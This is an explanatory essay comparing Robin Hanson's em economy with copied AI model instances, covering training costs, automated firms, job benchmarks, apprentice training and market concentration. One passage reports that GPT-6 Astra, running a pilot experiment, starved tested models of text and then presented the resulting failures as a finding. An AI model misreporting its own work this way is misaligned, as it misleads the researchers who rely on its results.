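### When a job changes before the career ends

Hanson accepts that many ems' jobs would change before their careers ended. If the economy doubled every month, an em running at human speed would see it double twelve times in one year of work. Most of the em's training could soon be out of date.

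If an em runs at a thousand times human speed, the economy changes little during most of its career, because a month lasts about 83 subjective years. But faster ems have to be closer together to avoid noticeable delays in conversation, within about 15 kilometres at that speed. Hanson chose his typical speed to balance these two pressures.

This solution isn't available to ems who work with humans or operate large, slow machines, because their work would gain nothing from extra speed. They would have to retrain or be replaced by newer copies far more often. Each round of training would yield fewer years of work, so the low training costs in the earlier examples would no longer apply.

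### The loss of different ways of thinking

Hanson saw in 1994 that like-minded copies would be at a disadvantage in creative trades, and research is a clear example. If ten independent teams each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. Ten copies of one team are likely to try the same things at first, so their combined chance may be little better than 10 per cent. Every copy also shares any weakness that went unnoticed during the original's training.

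Hanson later gave more weight to the benefits of uniformity. When someone in the audience for *The Age of Em* suggested that demand for uniqueness would keep wages up, he replied that buyers in most industries want only limited variety. He said that in most workplaces "creativity looks like error", and that employers today have to put up with more variety among workers than they would like. They pay most for graduates of elite universities, which in his view do the most to make people uniform.

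The argument for copying only the best trainee is reasonable for a job like processing insurance claims, where the employer already knows what a good result looks like. It is weaker for research or design, where the employer is paying for an idea that nobody has had. Hanson expects em teams to combine different thinking styles and sources of information, which would help each team, but copies of the same team would still think alike until their experiences diverged. For this kind of work, a clan might do better to copy several good trainees with different approaches.

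## How far the reasoning applies to AI systems

AI companies already train a model once and run as many copies, called instances, as customers will pay for. In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu wrote for Epoch AI that developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while an instance needs only a few dozen. The cost formula for ems therefore fits AI models, which don't require brain scans. The number of instances the world can run is also rising fast. A November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year.

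### Why twice the chips could give four times the output

In the em examples, extra copies only spread a fixed training cost over more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI has a further advantage, because a developer who plans to run many instances can afford to train a better model, and every instance then gets more done with the same hardware.

The argument starts from a trade-off between training a model and running it. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). Either choice raises the cost of training but lowers the cost of each later answer. A developer can instead spend less on training and let a weaker model reason at length, or make several attempts and keep the best.

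Let T be the computing power that goes into training and I the computing power that goes into running instances. Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions:

- With the same model, doubling I doubles output, because it runs twice as many instances.
- If a developer divides T by some factor x, multiplying I by x^c keeps output the same. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

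Together these give:

output ∝ I × T^c

Doubling both kinds of computing multiplies output by 2^(1+c), or four if c is 1. Their example uses units of 10^26 arithmetic operations:

| Model | Training | Running | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The trade-off usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that a developer who expands training and running together never has to push the trade-off beyond that range. They accept that the gains must eventually end, because every product needs some minimum amount of computing. For example, a model needs at least about one operation to write a word. They also assume constant prices, but four times as many contract reviews would probably sell for less than four times as much.

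Erdil and Besiroglu then imagine an economy in which AI makes computer chips, using some for training and the rest to make more chips. Growth in Hanson's AK model is steady, but here it accelerates, because better models make chips faster. They estimate informally that, when c is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the stock of chips doubles. Solving their equations gives a smaller increase, eventually about 41 per cent per doubling. Chips in this economy never wear out and are the only form of capital, so the model leaves out the mines and power stations that slow industrial growth in more detailed estimates.

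### Firms that copy their best workers

Dwarkesh Patel worked with Erdil and Besiroglu on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, which describes a company staffed entirely by AI. He imagines Google running a million copies of an AI as good as its best engineers. Like Hanson, he expects employers to copy whole teams that have worked well together. He says he isn't writing about emulations and is only 25 per cent sure the account is roughly right.

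Patel goes further than Hanson on management. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot read every customer message, but copies of an AI chief executive could. They could replace 30,000 middle managers and report to a central model that absorbs what each copy has learned. Patel thinks employees would then stop pursuing their own goals at the firm's expense. Shareholders would find the company harder to oversee, because the central model would have all the information about it and they would have no more than they do now.

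The expensive jobs in such a firm would be those that justify a lot of computing. Patel suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year running its central model, since one good strategic decision could be worth billions.

### Where AI models differ from ems

Hanson's workers are black boxes. When a reader at Econlib suggested that engineers would remove an em's self-awareness, he replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain they could cut out and leave the rest working. Developers can, however, retrain an AI model, distil it into a smaller one and, to some extent, combine what different versions have learned. A clan of plumbers loses nearly all of its experience when its spurs end, whereas an AI firm could train its next model on the records of every job. Patel's central model depends on doing this almost perfectly, which is the most speculative part of his account.

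Distillation can make a specialist model smaller and cheaper to run than a general one, whereas a specialist em still needs hardware for a whole brain. Patel expects models to specialize in skills more than in facts, because facts take up little space. He notes that Wikipedia's best articles contain less than five megabytes of text. Rivals may also be able to use distillation to train a competing model on outputs they have bought, which is a legal or semi-legal alternative to mind theft.

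A single AI model can be trained to do many jobs. If a developer spends $10 billion training a model whose instances do ten million worker-years of work across all trades, training adds $1,000 to the cost of each worker-year, even in a trade that needs only three workers. In the em example, training cost $10,000 per worker-year in a trade with ten copies. Hanson's distinction between mass and niche labour markets therefore matters much less for AI, unless a niche needs expensive training of its own. However, a model can be replaced early. If a better one replaced it after a tenth of its expected work, training would also cost $10,000 per worker-year.

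AI models earn no wages, but Hanson's conclusion about human wages doesn't depend on paying the machines. Much of his wage argument concerns who would agree to be copied and at what pay, whereas for AI an owner makes that decision. The owner can set one price for all instances, so no copy can undercut the rest. That removes one threat to recovering the cost of training, though rival models remain. Hanson expected wages to make up a larger share of world income as ems multiplied. With AI, the money goes to the owners of models and chips, while customers gain from lower prices. Hardware suppliers already receive a lot of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

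An instance may also forget what it learns at work. A model's weights (the numbers that training sets) usually stay fixed while it is in use. An instance can write notes for later instances, but otherwise it resembles a spur. This limitation would matter most in jobs that depend on long experience, which Hanson assigned to long-lived ems. If developers solve it, AI will have an advantage over ems, because what one instance learns could be passed to all the others.

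### How Hanson and Caplan compare the two

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that progress in computer science comes in fairly small steps, so no single team is likely to invent AGI. He concluded that ems would still find plenty of work whenever they arrived. He thought his scenario would remain relevant even if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income at first.

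In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hanson compared ems with large language models, likened human brains to old software systems, and discussed whether language models could be merged. The interview also covered the prospect of full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, and why chess and routine benchmarks are poor predictors of AI's performance in the economy. His point about benchmarks has held up well, but recent progress makes the timetable look much too slow.

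Caplan argued at Econlib that Hanson overstates the difference between ems and AI in general. Caplan expected employers to copy docile workaholics, who would have few typically human traits. This is a good objection to Hanson's descriptions of em friendship and leisure, but it doesn't affect the differences in training, because even a docile em would have to learn its trade and could not merge with its copies.

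### Whether copied AI workers are replacing people

Making many copies of a trained worker helps only if the worker can do the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six leading models five kinds of work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research, and marked the results as they would an employee's. Staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

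Copying a flawed worker is risky. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a discovery about the models. A human researcher can make the same mistake, but a thousand instances of GPT-6 Astra might all make it.

In November 2026, Epoch AI repeated the exercise. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard for employees. The results understate how much work AI has taken over, because a test that drops each task once AI masters it will keep showing that people are needed. The team had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

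The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers a broader sample of work, drawn from real freelance commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compared each model's work with what a paid professional had delivered. By July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent for the best agent less than a year earlier. An automated judge passed 17.9 per cent of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed only 6.3 per cent, so choosing the best worker to copy would still take human judges for this kind of work.

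Even a high benchmark score would not prove that AI can do a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that such tests use well-defined tasks that need little outside context. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a large test of realistic job tasks, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

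Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) cites research showing that hiring has fallen for entry-level workers, but not for experienced ones, in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. AI doing junior work would produce this pattern. A general slump in those occupations is a less likely explanation, because hiring of experienced workers has not fallen. But firms that want to save money for other reasons often stop recruiting juniors first, which would produce the same pattern. Stronger evidence would come from comparing similar firms whose junior hiring moved together until some of them adopted AI.

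### What happens to human apprentices

A fall in junior hiring could leave fewer experts later, because experts start out as juniors. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano explains that firms are reluctant to pay for general training because a rival can hire the worker afterwards, a problem the economist Gary Becker identified. Law firms get around this by billing $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews, so routine work funds the junior's training. If AI does that work, juniors bring in less money to cover their training.

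Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. Their result depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number e, about 2.72, training juniors is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose a junior lawyer earns only living costs during training and can leave at any time to sell what they already know. To keep the junior, the firm must hold back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, this means the junior's output can grow by 10 per cent a year until graduation. In today's money, the firm gains:

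gain = G × T × e^(−rT)

where G is a graduate's yearly output, T is the length of training in years and r is the interest rate. Longer training gives the firm more years of cheap work, but the junior starts at a lower level. The gain is greatest when T = 1/r, which is ten years here, and the junior then starts at G/e, or 37 per cent of a graduate's output.

As long as AI can do only work below that starting level, the firm has no reason to change. Once AI passes that level, juniors have to start closer to graduation, and the firm has less left to teach them. The figures below are illustrative and assume a graduate produces $500,000 a year.

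| Output of a novice who just outperforms AI | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5 | 10 years | $1.84 million |
| $250,000 | 2 | 6.9 years | $1.73 million |
| $400,000 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | $0.89 million |
| $450,000 | 1.11 | 1.1 years | $0.47 million |

The loss is small just below the threshold and grows quickly as AI approaches a graduate's level. AI can also make experts more productive. If it doubled a graduate's output to $1 million and raised a novice's to $400,000, the ratio would be 2.5, slightly below e, but the firm would gain about $3.67 million, twice as much as before. A ratio below e is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself mean training will stop.

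Rayo told Kellogg Insight that if training became unprofitable across the workforce, society would start losing knowledge. He suggested that universities could train students until they are immediately more useful than AI alone. Graduates could also repay firms by accepting lower pay, or governments could offer grants and loans.

An em clan avoids the problem by taking a share of its members' later earnings, and it needs only a few successful trainees. Copying AI models would not replace human experts in the same way if the models could do junior work but not senior work. There could then be any number of junior workers but fewer and fewer people able to supervise them. If models also learn to do senior work, losing human experts will matter less for output.

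### Whether a few models would dominate

Work could be more concentrated among AI models than among Hanson's thousand or so leading clans, because one model can serve many trades. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) explored this in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* by simulating a freelance market in which agents bid for jobs, build reputations and sometimes skip a round of bidding to train. An agent that can take several jobs at once wins more of them, and its reputation helps it win later ones.

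In simulations with 100 agents making random choices, concentration depended heavily on how varied the work was. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one agent takes everything), was 0.70 when every job needed the same skill. With 64 skills it fell to 0.24, because agents found niches. This supports Hanson's view that niches protect smaller clans, but the simulated agents had to train in each skill separately, so a general model good at all 64 could still dominate.

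Chiu and colleagues also ran the market with eight language models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, took the largest share of the market, at 15 per cent. Its winning bids averaged 55 per cent of the client's budget, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-5, which came second with 14.2 per cent of the market. When agents could see earlier winning prices, average winning bids fell from 71 to 61 per cent of the budget, and agents generally trained less. This resembles Hanson's account of ems undercutting one another until nobody can recover the cost of training.

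Chiu and colleagues left computing costs out of the simulation, so the low bids don't show that the open-weight model was cheaper to run. The main experiments also set the quality of the work by a simulated skill level rather than by what each model could do. Real customers may have less choice. On the freelance projects that the Center for AI Safety tested, Claude Fable 5 did acceptable work two and a half times as often as GPT-5.5, a far larger gap than the three per cent Hanson estimated between the best and second-best em.

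A cheap rival limits the leader's price only on jobs the rival can do. For routine work that many models do well, competition should push prices close to running cost, as Hanson expected for ems. For harder work, the owner of the best model can charge more until another model catches up. That lead may not last long, since the previous leader in the freelance tests had managed only 4.2 per cent.

Patel asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether the first fully automated firm might absorb the whole economy, since it could copy a worker for any task instead of paying another company. He expects firms to become much larger, but thinks they would still need profits and losses in an outside market to judge whether their plans were working. He also thinks a firm's advantage would come from its data and intellectual property once any competitor could copy equally skilled workers.
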